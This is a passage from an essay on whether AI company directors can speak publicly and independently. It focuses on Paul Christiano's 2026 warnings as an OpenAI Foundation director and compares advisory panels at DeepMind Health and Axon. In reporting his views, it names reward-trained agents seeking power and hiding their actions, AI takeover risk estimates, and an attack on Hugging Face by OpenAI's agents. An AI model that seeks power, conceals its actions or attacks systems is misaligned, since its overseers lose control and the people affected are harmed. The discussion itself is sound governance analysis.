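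Saying that she speaks as a private citizen does little to change a director's duties. Her duty of confidentiality covers the information whatever role she claims when she repeats it. Delaware judges have reasoned that a person with "only one brain" cannot know something as a director and not know it as a fund manager, and the same must be true of a director and a private citizen. The duty of loyalty works in much the same way. Simon Michael, a director of Shocking Technologies, had his own investment to protect when he telephoned Littelfuse, but he still owed the company his loyalty. No Delaware court appears to have held that a director can suspend either duty by announcing that she speaks for herself.

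Academics may expect more from a disclaimer because the AAUP's statement protects professors' freedom to speak and asks them to use one in return. Tarn has no such agreement with Amsel. A board may require its directors to use a disclaimer and still object to what they say, or it may ask them to leave public statements to the chair.

### Christiano's statement of September 2026

On 9 September, the day OpenAI announced his appointment, Christiano explained why he thought people might soon lose control of AI. He said AI systems might take over AI research completely within months or several years. Six months of automated research could then improve algorithms more than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He also said developers train AI agents to earn as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to seek power and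 hide their actions. If developers built superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without better alignment, he expected humanity to lose control of it permanently, and "most people could die".

In a footnote he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He called these figures subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model. They imply a risk of nearly 6% in each of the second and third years.

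The statement is alarming, but it may have been milder than what he would have written without the board seat. When other researchers discussed it online, he added some notes on his public communication, which several readers took to mean that he had softened his tone because he was a director. One replied that the statement was still stark by his earlier standards. Being a director might have softened his tone while the growing danger made it harsher, so comparing the statement with his earlier writing could not separate the two effects.

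### The lectures and the podcast

At a meeting with journalists in October, Christiano predicted that people would soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow, according to Scott's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). From 9 to 11 November he gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*).

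At the opening lecture he told the audience that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports that he also discussed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the need to be able to slow or stop AI development. At the second lecture he said the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high, and called the recent surge of AI results in mathematics "an extremely alarming warning shot". He argued that because machine learning resembles mathematics in some ways, AI research might speed up in the same way.

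A week later Christiano gave a 99-minute interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduced him as a new member of OpenAI's board who was "speaking as a private citizen". Christiano also stressed this and said he was not reporting the board's views, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

He mainly proposed that AI developers stop improving their training algorithms until their security was better. "I think they should stop that right now," he said. If OpenAI discovered next year that its models were becoming uncontrollable, it might want to slow down. But if China had already stolen the models or the methods for building them, it could continue without OpenAI, so slowing down would no longer make anyone much safer. Every improvement that a thief can copy makes this problem worse. He thought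 that fixing security would take at least months, possibly six to twelve, and admitted that few people shared his view.

Christiano gave several easily confused estimates that autumn. The lecture figures come from Wilkins (2026), *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*.

| When | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Catastrophic loss of control | One year | 4% |
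| 9 September | Catastrophic loss of control | Three years | 15% |
| November lectures | AI misalignment ends normal life for the listener, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | One year | "Maybe 20 percent" |
| November lectures | AI takeover, if developers build AI as fast as they can | Not given | About 50% |
| 16 November | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| 16 November | Superintelligence, if the industry does not slow down | One year | About one in three |

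The 20% figure covers more than a successful AI takeover, since even a failed attempt could ruin someone's life through collateral damage. The move from 4% to 10% may also be smaller than it looks. In relative terms, 4% could be considered closer to 10% than to 1%, because 10% is two and a half times 4%, while 4% is four times 1%. Still, he had clearly become more worried. Constantin reports that he cited hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month, and a finding by the evaluation group METR about faster progress at Anthropic.

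### OpenAI's response

OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly to the lectures or the interview. It would have had trouble objecting, because the OpenAI Foundation's announcement had praised Christiano for taking seriously "the possibility that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks", and he then discussed that possibility in public.

The company has been silent in public, but someone may have complained privately, as Altman first did about Helen Toner's paper. The press reported his objection only after the board had dismissed him. Toner's criticism was much milder than Christiano's, but she had presented Anthropic as the better example. Christiano criticised OpenAI and Anthropic together, which is less likely to look disloyal.

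He may also be harder to remove than Toner was, because OpenAI had promised the attorneys general a second nonprofit-only director and he fills that role. If the Foundation dismissed him, it would need a replacement to keep the promise and would have to explain the dismissal to two offices that supervise it.

### Which kinds of statement did he make?

Most of Christiano's remarks were general views on AI risk and policy. He could have said the same about automated research, or about AI systems that recognise when someone is testing them, without joining a board. In September he criticised the company, saying that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track. Since he was only just joining, the criticism presumably rested on public facts and on what he had learned as a researcher and government adviser.

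Christiano's comments on security are harder to classify. By Constantin's account, he said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He said they had reached Slack or OpenAI's shared code, with enough access to take most of the work on algorithms. Patel mentioned researchers who had used Anthropic's Claude to reach OpenAI's internal code, so at least part of this was already public. Christiano has no seat at Anthropic, which suggests he was using public reports about that company too.

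A member of OpenAI's safety committee could be expected to know from private papers how much an intruder could have taken, so listeners may hear his estimate as inside information even if he worked it out from a published report. He could reduce this risk by naming the public source each time he makes such a claim. That would also protect him if OpenAI accused him of a leak.

Christiano does not appear to have described any board discussion. He said a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to it but, as Constantin points out, he did not say where anyone stood. That was probably the most useful information he left out. Public pressure on Anthropic might help if OpenAI's leaders privately favour a pause and are waiting for Anthropic, but it should be directed at OpenAI's leaders if they oppose one.

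He did reveal one thing about his colleagues, writing in September that he was "encouraged" by how seriously the other members of the SSC, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leadership took these issues. That judgement must have come at least partly from private conversations. Few companies would object to such a remark, but many would object if a director wrote that the leadership did not take safety seriously. When directors can report good impressions more freely than bad ones, the public hears a selection of remarks that favours the company, even if every remark is sincere.

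### Whom did the audience hear?

A disclaimer can make clear that a director is speaking personally, but it can't make listeners forget the director's position, which most of the headlines about Christiano mentioned. Newsweek's headline on 11 November described him as an "OpenAI board member". The next day, the same reporter covered his lectures again under a headline that called him an "expert". That second article, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), introduced him as an AI safety researcher and mentioned the board seat only further down. Both descriptions are accurate, but they give readers different reasons to trust him.

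Some listeners did judge him mainly as a researcher. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström gave the speaker's words "considerable weight" because of the speaker's standing in AI safety and former government post. Constantin's article put the board seat in the headline and the disclaimer directly below it. This was probably the fairest approach, because it showed readers a possible reason for bias while making clear that the forecast was personal and not OpenAI's.

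Speaking as a "private citizen" also has to mean that Christiano was not speaking for the government body he advised. During the podcast he argued that continuing to improve algorithms while security was weak was bad for US national security. A listener who knew of his advisory role might reasonably have wondered whether officials agreed.

The board seat almost certainly brought him a larger audience. Many researchers think AI could kill a lot of people, but newspapers rarely put them in a headline. Some of the attention may come from people who wrongly assume that a director of OpenAI must have seen something frightening inside the company, when he is describing results they could look up themselves.

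### The argument for incompatibility

One researcher reacted to Christiano's appointment by giving up membership of a research community where Christiano has a lot of influence. This researcher read the appointment as a commitment not to speak honestly about companies like OpenAI. The prediction was too strong, since two months later Christiano told those companies to stop part of their work. But there is a more careful version of the worry:

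1. A director has evidence about the company that she can't use in public.
2. Her position gives her reasons to soften what she does say.
3. Listeners can't measure how much she has softened it.
4. Commentary is independent only if listeners can take it as the speaker's full and honest judgement.
5. So a director's public commentary is not independent.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but they are true to different degrees, and it matters whether the director is talking about AI in general or about her own company.

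### Evidence a director can't use

Directors certainly hold such evidence, but an outside critic can't use it either, because she has never seen it. If Amsel relies only on public facts, her listeners can check her reasoning without having to trust her. Christiano's argument about security partly works this way, because anyone can read how researchers got into OpenAI's code and ask whether a foreign intelligence service could do the same.

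This reply is weaker for probabilities, because an honest probability reflects everything a person knows. Suppose Amsel has said publicly that Tarn's next model has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident. She then reads in her board papers that the model failed several tests, and raises her private estimate to 20%. A radio interviewer asks for her current estimate.

If she says 20% when nothing public has changed, listeners will guess that she has seen bad news at Tarn. If she says 5%, she is giving a figure she no longer believes. She could truthfully say that the published evidence alone suggests 5%, but she would know that people would rely on a figure that was much too low. Her best choice is probably to refuse to give any figures about Tarn from the day she joins, so that nobody can read anything into her refusal.

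Christiano described his September estimate as "all-things-considered" and made it before he had done any work on the committee. He made his November estimates after two months in the role. The public reasons he gave for his greater concern may fully explain it, but it would still help if he said whether his figures leave out what he has learned as a director. An estimate for the whole industry reveals less about OpenAI than an estimate for OpenAI alone would. But only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a secret about one of them could change the industry figure quite a lot.

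### Reasons to soften

Toner's experience gives any director a reason to self-censor, meaning to hold back opinions they are legally free to express. Members of a safety committee have a second reason, because when they speak about safety they are partly judging their own work. Christiano belongs to a committee whose job is to notice when AI development is starting to go wrong. In the podcast he said, speaking broadly, that "our risk assessment and governance" were probably not mature enough to do that.

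A director may censor herself without feeling she is hiding anything. After some months of meetings she probably likes some of the managers and has heard their reasons, so a harsh sentence she would once have published starts to seem unfair. Sometimes it is unfair, so milder criticism from a director is not always a sign of weakness. If Amsel learns that Tarn published its safety report late because engineers were repairing a flaw the report had uncovered, she should be milder than an outsider who doesn't know this.

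A director may also feel pressure to speak more harshly, for example to prove wrong the friends who accuse her of selling out. It is hard to see how a company gains from telling an audience that its industry will probably kill them, though a cynic might say that warnings about the enormous power of AI make the company's products sound impressive.

Christiano's bluntness is the best evidence against a board seat having a large effect on what directors say in public. In 2023, when he held no board seat at OpenAI, Fortune (2023) reported him saying that if the AI systems people had put everywhere wanted to kill us, "they would definitely kill us". His lectures as a director were at least as frightening, and his timescales were much shorter.

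However, Christiano was blunt mainly about AI and the industry. He usually discussed OpenAI together with other developers, and he does not appear to have publicly blamed any of its managers for the incidents of 2026. There may be nothing to blame them for, or he may be raising his concerns in private. His statements about human extinction can't show whether he is holding back about OpenAI, because the company has much less reason to mind them than criticism of its own conduct.

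### Can listeners correct for it?

Listeners don't know how much a particular director has softened her risk estimates, so they can't correct for it exactly, as they could if every director halved hers. But they may know that she would understate a risk rather than exaggerate it. Suppose Amsel never exaggerates and might have cut her figure by up to half. If she says 10%, her real estimate is between 10% and 20%, so listeners can treat her figure as a minimum.

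Because a board seat puts pressure on a director to soften criticism, her warnings are more reliable than her reassurances. When Christiano describes a 10% risk, listeners can reasonably assume that his board seat did not inflate the figure much. They should be more careful with his remark that OpenAI's leaders take safety seriously, because the pressure to soften would encourage him to say that. The 10% figure may still be wrong, since a sincere expert can be mistaken.

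A long public record also helps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, wrote that the world Christiano described was remarkably close to the one he might have outlined in 2016, except for the timing. Christiano had not yet worked at OpenAI in 2016, so his views from that year provide a baseline that neither his job there nor the non-disparagement agreement he later signed could have affected. People would have noticed if he had suddenly become more optimistic after joining the board.

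Newspaper readers might not notice a smaller change. The people who discussed his September statement disagreed about what he used to sound like. Some remembered him as an optimistic counterweight to more pessimistic researchers, while others pointed out that even then he had said he was extremely unhappy about the level of risk. If people who have followed him for years disagree about this, a newspaper reader has little chance of judging how much he has changed.

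Directors can help readers interpret their public statements by disclosing how the role affects what they say. By indicating that his role had affected his tone, Christiano at least warned readers that he might otherwise have used stronger wording. He could go further and list the subjects he avoids. If a director says "I don't comment on OpenAI's releases", listeners know not to read anything into her silence about a release. A general admission that she softens her remarks doesn't tell them which ones she has softened.

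### How independent does a critic have to be?

The argument also treats independence as all or nothing. A professor may soften her criticism of a company that gives her laboratory early access to its models or hires her students, and listeners can't measure that either. A former employee may be friends with people she criticises. If we ignored everyone with an unmeasured reason to hold back, we would ignore most of the people who understand the subject.

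It makes more sense to ask how much a board seat adds to the pressures everyone is under. It probably adds fairly little when a director discusses AI in general, and Christiano's lectures are good evidence for this. It adds a great deal when she judges her own company. A director of OpenAI knows its secrets, has colleagues there and is responsible for its decisions, all of which directly affect what she might say about it. The argument therefore shows that nobody should rely on a director as an independent judge of her own company, but not that directors have to give up public commentary. Someone who wants to know whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough should listen to Christiano and also ask people who have never sat on its board.

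### Does staying undercut the warning?

Wilkins, a correspondent for the technology site Futurism, thought Christiano's position was "undermined by his actions". Wilkins asked why AI researchers don't spend every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls" if they really believe their companies' products could wipe out humanity.

This is weak as a claim about sincerity. Someone who believes that a factory is about to explode has a good reason to join its safety committee, especially if the committee can stop the machines. Christiano wrote in September that he was joining because "we could significantly reduce risk" if OpenAI rose to the occasion. He might be mistaken about that, but it is consistent with his warnings. Resigning would not remove the danger, and it would leave the committee without one of its few specialists.

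The charge is stronger if it is about how OpenAI benefits from having him on its board. The *OpenAI Report Card* said that the timing of his appointment, little more than a month after the Hugging Face incident made headlines, looked more like a "PR move" than proactive governance. If his presence reassures regulators and the public, his reputation helps OpenAI continue the work he thinks it should stop.

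His speeches partly cancel this benefit. A company that appointed him only to reassure the public would not have wanted headlines about one of its directors putting the chance of an AI takeover at 10%. But a company can tolerate alarming speeches that don't interfere with its plans, and may even get credit for doing so.

The best test is what Christiano can get OpenAI to do. The SSC can clearly stop a release, but he asked for a halt to improvements in training algorithms, which happen long before any release. The committee can also require other measures to reduce risk, but it is unclear whether these could include a pause in research. He may have been asking the public for something his committee cannot order. He may also have proposed it to his colleagues without persuading them, or he may not have proposed it yet. The public can't tell. The charge that he undercuts his own warnings will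 become more serious if OpenAI continues this work for a year while he remains on the board.

### Trading a public voice for influence

One participant in the September discussion defended the appointment as a sensible division of labour. Some thoughtful people could give up speaking publicly to influence powerful organisations from within, while others stayed independent and told the public what they thought. On this view, nobody should expect Christiano to do both.

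This works only if enough knowledgeable people stay outside the companies. Companies want to recruit the most respected critics, and may take several from the same school of thought. Another participant often wondered what Christiano would make of a new development, and asked who else held similar views and still wrote about them. The closest substitute that came to mind was Geoffrey Irving, who posted much less often than Christiano used to.

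The same person thought it was crazy that people so calmly accepted having to choose between influence and a public voice. Boards help create that choice. Security and frank discussion require some secrecy, but they don't require directors to stay silent when a published safety report is poor. The public loses less when a critic joins a board that allows more of this criticism.

Christiano may have lost less of his public voice by joining OpenAI's board than it first seems. One reader recalls that he largely stopped commenting in the places where AI safety researchers talk to each other when he joined the US government in 2024, before OpenAI appointed him. In his first ten weeks on the board, he published a long statement, met journalists, gave three public lectures and recorded a 99-minute interview.

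## Ways to keep a public voice: agreed terms, advisory roles and resignation

Christiano has spoken freely so far, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any promise to let him do so. If his colleagues merely tolerate his lectures, they could stop tolerating them. An academic who wants firmer protection could agree terms before joining a board, advise the company from an outside panel instead, or join and be ready to resign.

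| Position | Access | Power | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director with agreed terms | Board papers and meetings | A vote | General views and criticism from public facts, but little of what the board papers contain |
| Member of an advisory panel | Whatever the company has agreed to show | Advice only | Whatever the panel's terms allow, sometimes including its findings inside the company |
| Former director | None | None | Open criticism, but still not the company's secrets |

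### Dean Ball's terms at OpenAI

A recent example of agreed terms involves an employee, not a director. Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, joined OpenAI in July 2026 to lead a new team on policy for the most advanced AI. He is not a professor, though he had been a visiting lecturer at Yale Law School, according to AI Magazine (2026).

Ball announced his move to OpenAI in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*. He wrote that nobody at the company would approve or edit his newsletter, his X posts or a book due in 2027 before publication, and that he could publicly disagree with OpenAI and its leaders. He called this independence the key factor in his decision and said he could not have taken the job without it.

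There were exceptions. Ball might be unable to comment on future product releases, other confidential plans, or a prominent lawsuit involving OpenAI, particularly if he knew non-public facts about the lawsuit. He also expected to adjust his tone to the new role, as he had when he worked in the White House, but said he would make those decisions himself.

These exceptions are fairly narrow, since an employee would have to keep most of that information secret anyway. They cover future releases, so Ball can apparently criticise a model once it is out. But we have only his description of the terms, because OpenAI does not appear to have published the agreement. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that his new boss, Jason Kwon, welcomed him and praised his thinking about risk and governance.

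Ball's post also leaves out what happens if OpenAI strongly objects to something he writes. A company that gives up the right to read an article in advance can still dismiss its author afterwards. Ball expected no stark disagreements, partly because he shares many of the company's aims, so the promise may never be seriously tested. Announcing it was still worthwhile, because breaking a public promise would embarrass OpenAI.

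### A speech clause for a director

A director's terms would have to deal with votes, board papers and re-election, which an employee does not have to worry about. Suppose Ruth Amsel and Tarn sign the following before her first board meeting:

> Professor Amsel may write and speak about AI, including about Tarn, without Tarn's approval. When she discusses Tarn, she will rely on published information and say that she is a director speaking for herself. She will send the chair any written criticism of Tarn two working days before it appears. Tarn may point out errors but may not delay publication. Once Tarn has announced a decision, she may say how she voted, but not how anyone else voted or what they said. Tarn's board will not reprimand her, withhold papers from her or drop her as a candidate because of anything these terms allow. If she resigns over a disagreement, she may say so and name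 its subject.

This would clearly permit her newspaper article on outside testing and her post about the late safety report. On the podcast, she could say she had voted to wait for the report, but could not describe the argument or mention what two other directors wanted. She still could not tell a journalist about the February test.

Tarn can agree to let her reveal her own vote because that information belongs to the company. Some boards would accept the rest but refuse this sentence, because it could show that the directors were divided.

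Toner could have given this kind of notice before publishing her paper. The company gets two days' warning but no right to approve the criticism. If the chair calls Amsel to ask her to reconsider, she can answer that Tarn has already agreed not to stop her. The notice applies only to written criticism because nobody can send a live interview in advance.

The clause could not cancel Amsel's duty of loyalty, since a private agreement is unlikely to excuse conduct that a company's charter cannot. It would not protect her if she timed a post to scare off the only investor who could save Tarn. But in ordinary circumstances, Tarn would find it very hard to argue that a post was disloyal after agreeing in writing that she could publish it.

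Tarn also cannot waive insider-trading law or release its customers' secrets, and its board cannot stop shareholders from voting her out. Even the promise not to drop her as a candidate may be hard to enforce, because directors are supposed to nominate whoever they think will serve the company best. The promise would mostly work as a public commitment, like Ball's.

Amsel should ask for these terms before she joins, when Tarn most wants her reputation, and she and Tarn should publish whatever they agree. People could then infer a little more from her silence. If Tarn publishes another safety report three weeks late and she says nothing, readers will know that no contract stopped her. They still won't know what she has read in the board papers, and no company is likely to sign a clause that would let her tell them.

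### DeepMind Health's reviewers

An outside panel can be free to publish what it finds inside a company but have no vote on what the company does. DeepMind, a London AI developer that Google bought in 2014, tried this with DeepMind Health, a business it founded in February 2016. The business's main product was Streams, a phone app that alerted hospital staff to signs of acute kidney injury. The app used patients' records, and many people were uneasy about a company so close to Google handling them.

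DeepMind appointed nine unpaid members to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, including two professors and the chair, Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament. According to the panel's first annual report (2017), members signed a short pledge instead of an NDA and could talk to the press "however and whenever" they wished. Their only obligation was to publish a report each year. They could spend their £50,000 budget on any expert without DeepMind's approval. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind agreed to increase the budget.

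Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who chose the reviewers, wrote that the company needed people "to yell at us". He admitted that its lawyers had needed some convincing to accept the lack of NDAs.

The reviewers used their freedom to criticise in public. They commissioned a legal opinion on DeepMind's use of patient data from the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, and criticised the original data agreement as unclear. They also hired outsiders to test the app's security and published the weaknesses, which were minor. Another consultant found that clinicians could not use the screen while wearing surgical gloves. A director who published a security audit of the company's product without permission would have faced serious consequences.

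DeepMind dealt with the security weaknesses and published its later hospital contracts, as the panel had recommended. But pressure also came from a regulator. The day before the panel's report came out in July 2017, the UK's Information Commissioner ruled that the Royal Free had broken data protection law when it gave DeepMind patients' details for testing the app.

A year later, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked whether a new chief executive, or Google's parent company Alphabet, could cancel the promises DeepMind Health had made beyond what the law required, such as never connecting patient data to Google accounts or services. The panel recommended that DeepMind find a way to make its public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners. It also wanted DeepMind to explain how it planned to make money, which BloombergQuint reported under the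 headline *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018).

King (2018) wrote on the company's behalf in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that the reviewers' "robust challenges make us better". Five months later, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) assured hospitals in *Scaling Streams with Google* that they would keep control of patients' data, but did not mention the reviewers. Research Professional News reported that the move would end the review panel.

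The move does not show that Google misused anyone's records. But the reviewers had asked how long a voluntary commitment would last under Alphabet, and their own panel was one such commitment. Unlike a board of directors, an advisory panel is not required by law, so a company can close it when it reorganises.

The panel had also become slightly less independent of DeepMind by then. In 2018 the reviewers agreed to accept £6,157 a year each and to give the company at least five working days' notice of anything they published outside the annual report. A DeepMind executive would have the final say on new members. The payment was sensible, because unpaid work favours people whose employers can spare them, and the notice was fair to the company. The executive's veto is harder to defend, because it let DeepMind decide who could join the panel reviewing it.

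An AI developer would probably not copy the original terms today, because a panel that examined an unreleased model might learn how to misuse it. Little about a kidney alert could hurt anybody if it were disclosed. An AI developer could more easily accept the terms that the ethics board worked under at Axon, a US company that makes Tasers and police body cameras.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon set up its AI ethics board in 2018 to advise it on AI products for the police. Its members were not directors of the company. By June 2019 the board had eleven members from computer science, law, policing and civil liberties. Each received $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two annual meetings.

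The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) explains that board members signed limited NDAs. They could discuss a product once Axon had made it public, but had to keep quiet about products still in development and ideas Axon had abandoned. They did not need permission to talk to journalists. Some civil rights advocates whom Axon invited still refused to join, partly because of the NDAs.

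If Amsel had advised Tarn on these terms, she would have had to keep the February test to herself until Tarn released the model on 3 March. After that, she could probably have told the public about it, as long as she revealed no trade secrets. As a director, she may not disclose it publicly at all. Tarn might reasonably ask for one more exception, for details that would help an attacker.

Axon listened to its ethics board for some years. The board concluded in its first report that face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras, and Axon agreed not to develop it for them. The board then published a report on number-plate readers in October 2019 and a review of its work in February 2021, according to *Axon AI Ethics Board* by the Policing Project, a New York University centre that supplied the board's staff. Members later said that Axon had also withdrawn a tool for collecting data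 from social media.

In May 2022 Axon's ethics board voted 8–4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, limited to situations in which a police officer might otherwise fire a gun. A gunman then killed children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools and other public places, along with live-streaming cameras. It had promised to consult the board before launching products that raised ethical concerns, but had never asked it about this use.

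Nine of the twelve members resigned four days later. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they disclosed the 8–4 vote and wrote that they had pleaded with Axon to hold back. Axon halted the project as they left. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, called it "unfortunate" that they had resigned before he could address their technical questions, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

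The former members kept publishing, and in January 2023 they released Policing Project's *Axon's Project ION* (2023), which gave their reasons for the May vote for the first time. They could presumably do this because Axon had already announced the drone, so the NDAs no longer covered it. Directors who left a company after a similar vote would not have had that permission.

The resignations and bad publicity seem to have made Axon halt its plan for Taser-armed drones within days, which an 8–4 vote had failed to do. But the halt was temporary, and Axon later bought a company that makes military drones, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

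Axon also returned to face recognition in December 2025, when about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, began testing cameras that looked for some 7,000 people on watch lists. Smith described the trial as early research and said that the technology had become much more accurate. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the ethics board, objected in the Associated Press article *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* that Axon had gone ahead without enough public debate, and he asked the company to publish its evaluations. He had to make that request through a news agency, although in 2019 his board had reported that Axon had never refused it information.

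### Resigning over a disagreement

A director who loses an argument about something important is usually expected to keep making her case inside the company, ask for her dissent to be recorded in the minutes, and resign if she can no longer accept responsibility for the result. This norm makes sense because a board works badly when a member campaigns against its decisions while still voting on new ones. Once she resigns, she no longer has to advance the company's interests and can criticise it, though she must still protect its secrets.

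But if directors resigned every time they lost a vote, boards would soon consist of people who never objected. Vice Chancellor Noble did not expect resignation from Simon Michael, who stayed on the board of Shocking Technologies and took his complaints to the shareholders. Resignation makes more sense when a director thinks something is seriously wrong, no longer expects to change it, and would mislead the public by staying on the board.

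Resignation also achieves little if nobody learns the reason. Many departing directors thank their colleagues and mention other commitments. For listed US companies, the Securities and Exchange Commission limits this vagueness through Item 5.02 of Form 8-K, which companies file to report important events between their regular accounts.

Suppose Tarn is listed, and Amsel resigns on a Monday because she disagrees with its practice of releasing models before their safety reports. If a senior executive knows her reason, Tarn has until Friday, four business days later, to report the resignation and briefly describe the disagreement. If she has explained her reasons in a letter, Tarn must file the letter too. Tarn must show her its account no later than the day it files, and if she disputes that account in writing, Tarn must publish her reply within two business days of receiving it.

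Amsel should therefore write the letter. One sentence about releases and late reports would be enough, and it would reveal nothing beyond what is already on Tarn's website. She should leave out the February test, because the filing rule does not allow her to publish secrets.

The rule does not cover every resignation. If a director blames her workload and has told no executive otherwise, the company has no disagreement to report. Unlisted companies such as OpenAI do not have to file the form. If OpenAI Group PBC goes public, the rule will cover its directors, including the bankers, but not Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, or Christiano, because both are only observers there. The public might therefore get no formal explanation if either of them left in protest.

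This secrecy also makes boardroom disputes hard to study. In *Boardroom Brawls*, an article about the finance scholar Anup Agrawal's research, Gerdes describes what happens inside boardrooms as "essentially a black box to outsiders". Agrawal and Chen's paper *Boardroom brawls* (2017) is an empirical study of disputes involving directors at public companies. Such research can count only the disputes that leave a public trace, so it cannot show how many directors disagreed just as strongly and left without saying so publicly.

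Dewally and Peck (2010), in *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, compared outside directors who publicly announced their resignations with those who left quietly. Those who left quietly were typically professional directors in their mid-sixties who had retired from other work. An academic who still publishes about AI does not fit that description, and she has a reputation to protect by explaining why she left. This is only a weak reason to expect a public explanation, because she also has a reason to leave politely if she hopes to join other boards.

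### Toner and McCauley after OpenAI

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley gave up their seats in November 2023 as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, not in protest. When the board dismissed him, it said he had not been consistently candid with it but gave no examples. Toner defended the dismissal in the press that December, again without giving examples.

In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale finished an investigation for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary. The firm attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the company's finances, and concluded that his conduct had not required the board to remove him. Altman rejoined the board. In a joint statement the same day, Toner and McCauley wrote that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", but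 did not say who had deceived whom.

They were more specific that May, six months after leaving, in an article for The Economist. They argued that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves under the pressure to make money, and that governments should regulate them. They added that several senior leaders at OpenAI had privately complained to the board that Altman was creating "a toxic culture of lying".

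Two days later Toner gave examples on a podcast. She said the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that two executives had described their experiences with him to the board and supplied screenshots.

She did not name the executives or publish what they had sent. Much of that became public only in October 2025, when Ilya Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors and that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had supplied screenshots for it. Toner and McCauley later gave fuller accounts under oath in *Musk v. Altman*.

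The new board rejected their criticism. Its chair, Bret Taylor, said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the subject. In a reply in The Economist, he and another new director, Larry Summers, pointed out that WilmerHale had examined about 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. They wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming.

In that reply, Taylor and Summers stressed that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal, but they did not address Toner's main complaint, that the board could not rely on what Altman told it. WilmerHale's finding of a breakdown in trust is consistent with her complaint. Whether his conduct justified dismissing him is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI did not publish the full report, which would have helped outsiders decide.

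On the podcast, Toner mostly described board business and other non-public facts, and statements of that kind carry the most legal risk. OpenAI does not appear to have sued her. A lawsuit would have drawn attention to her claims and forced OpenAI to hand over documents about them. Other former directors cannot count on the same restraint, especially if they reveal something a competitor could use.

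Toner and McCauley gave up two of the six votes on the old board for the freedom to speak. When the new board restored Altman's seat in March 2024, they could only issue a statement. The Axon members gave their reasons on the day they resigned, while the company was still deciding what to do, but the public heard Toner's examples half a year into the dispute, after Altman had won. At least one example, how the board learned of ChatGPT's release, could safely have come out earlier because it involved no trade secret or private message from a colleague. If OpenAI had agreed in advance that departing directors could give such an example, its staff and the public could have considered it in November 2023, before Altman returned.
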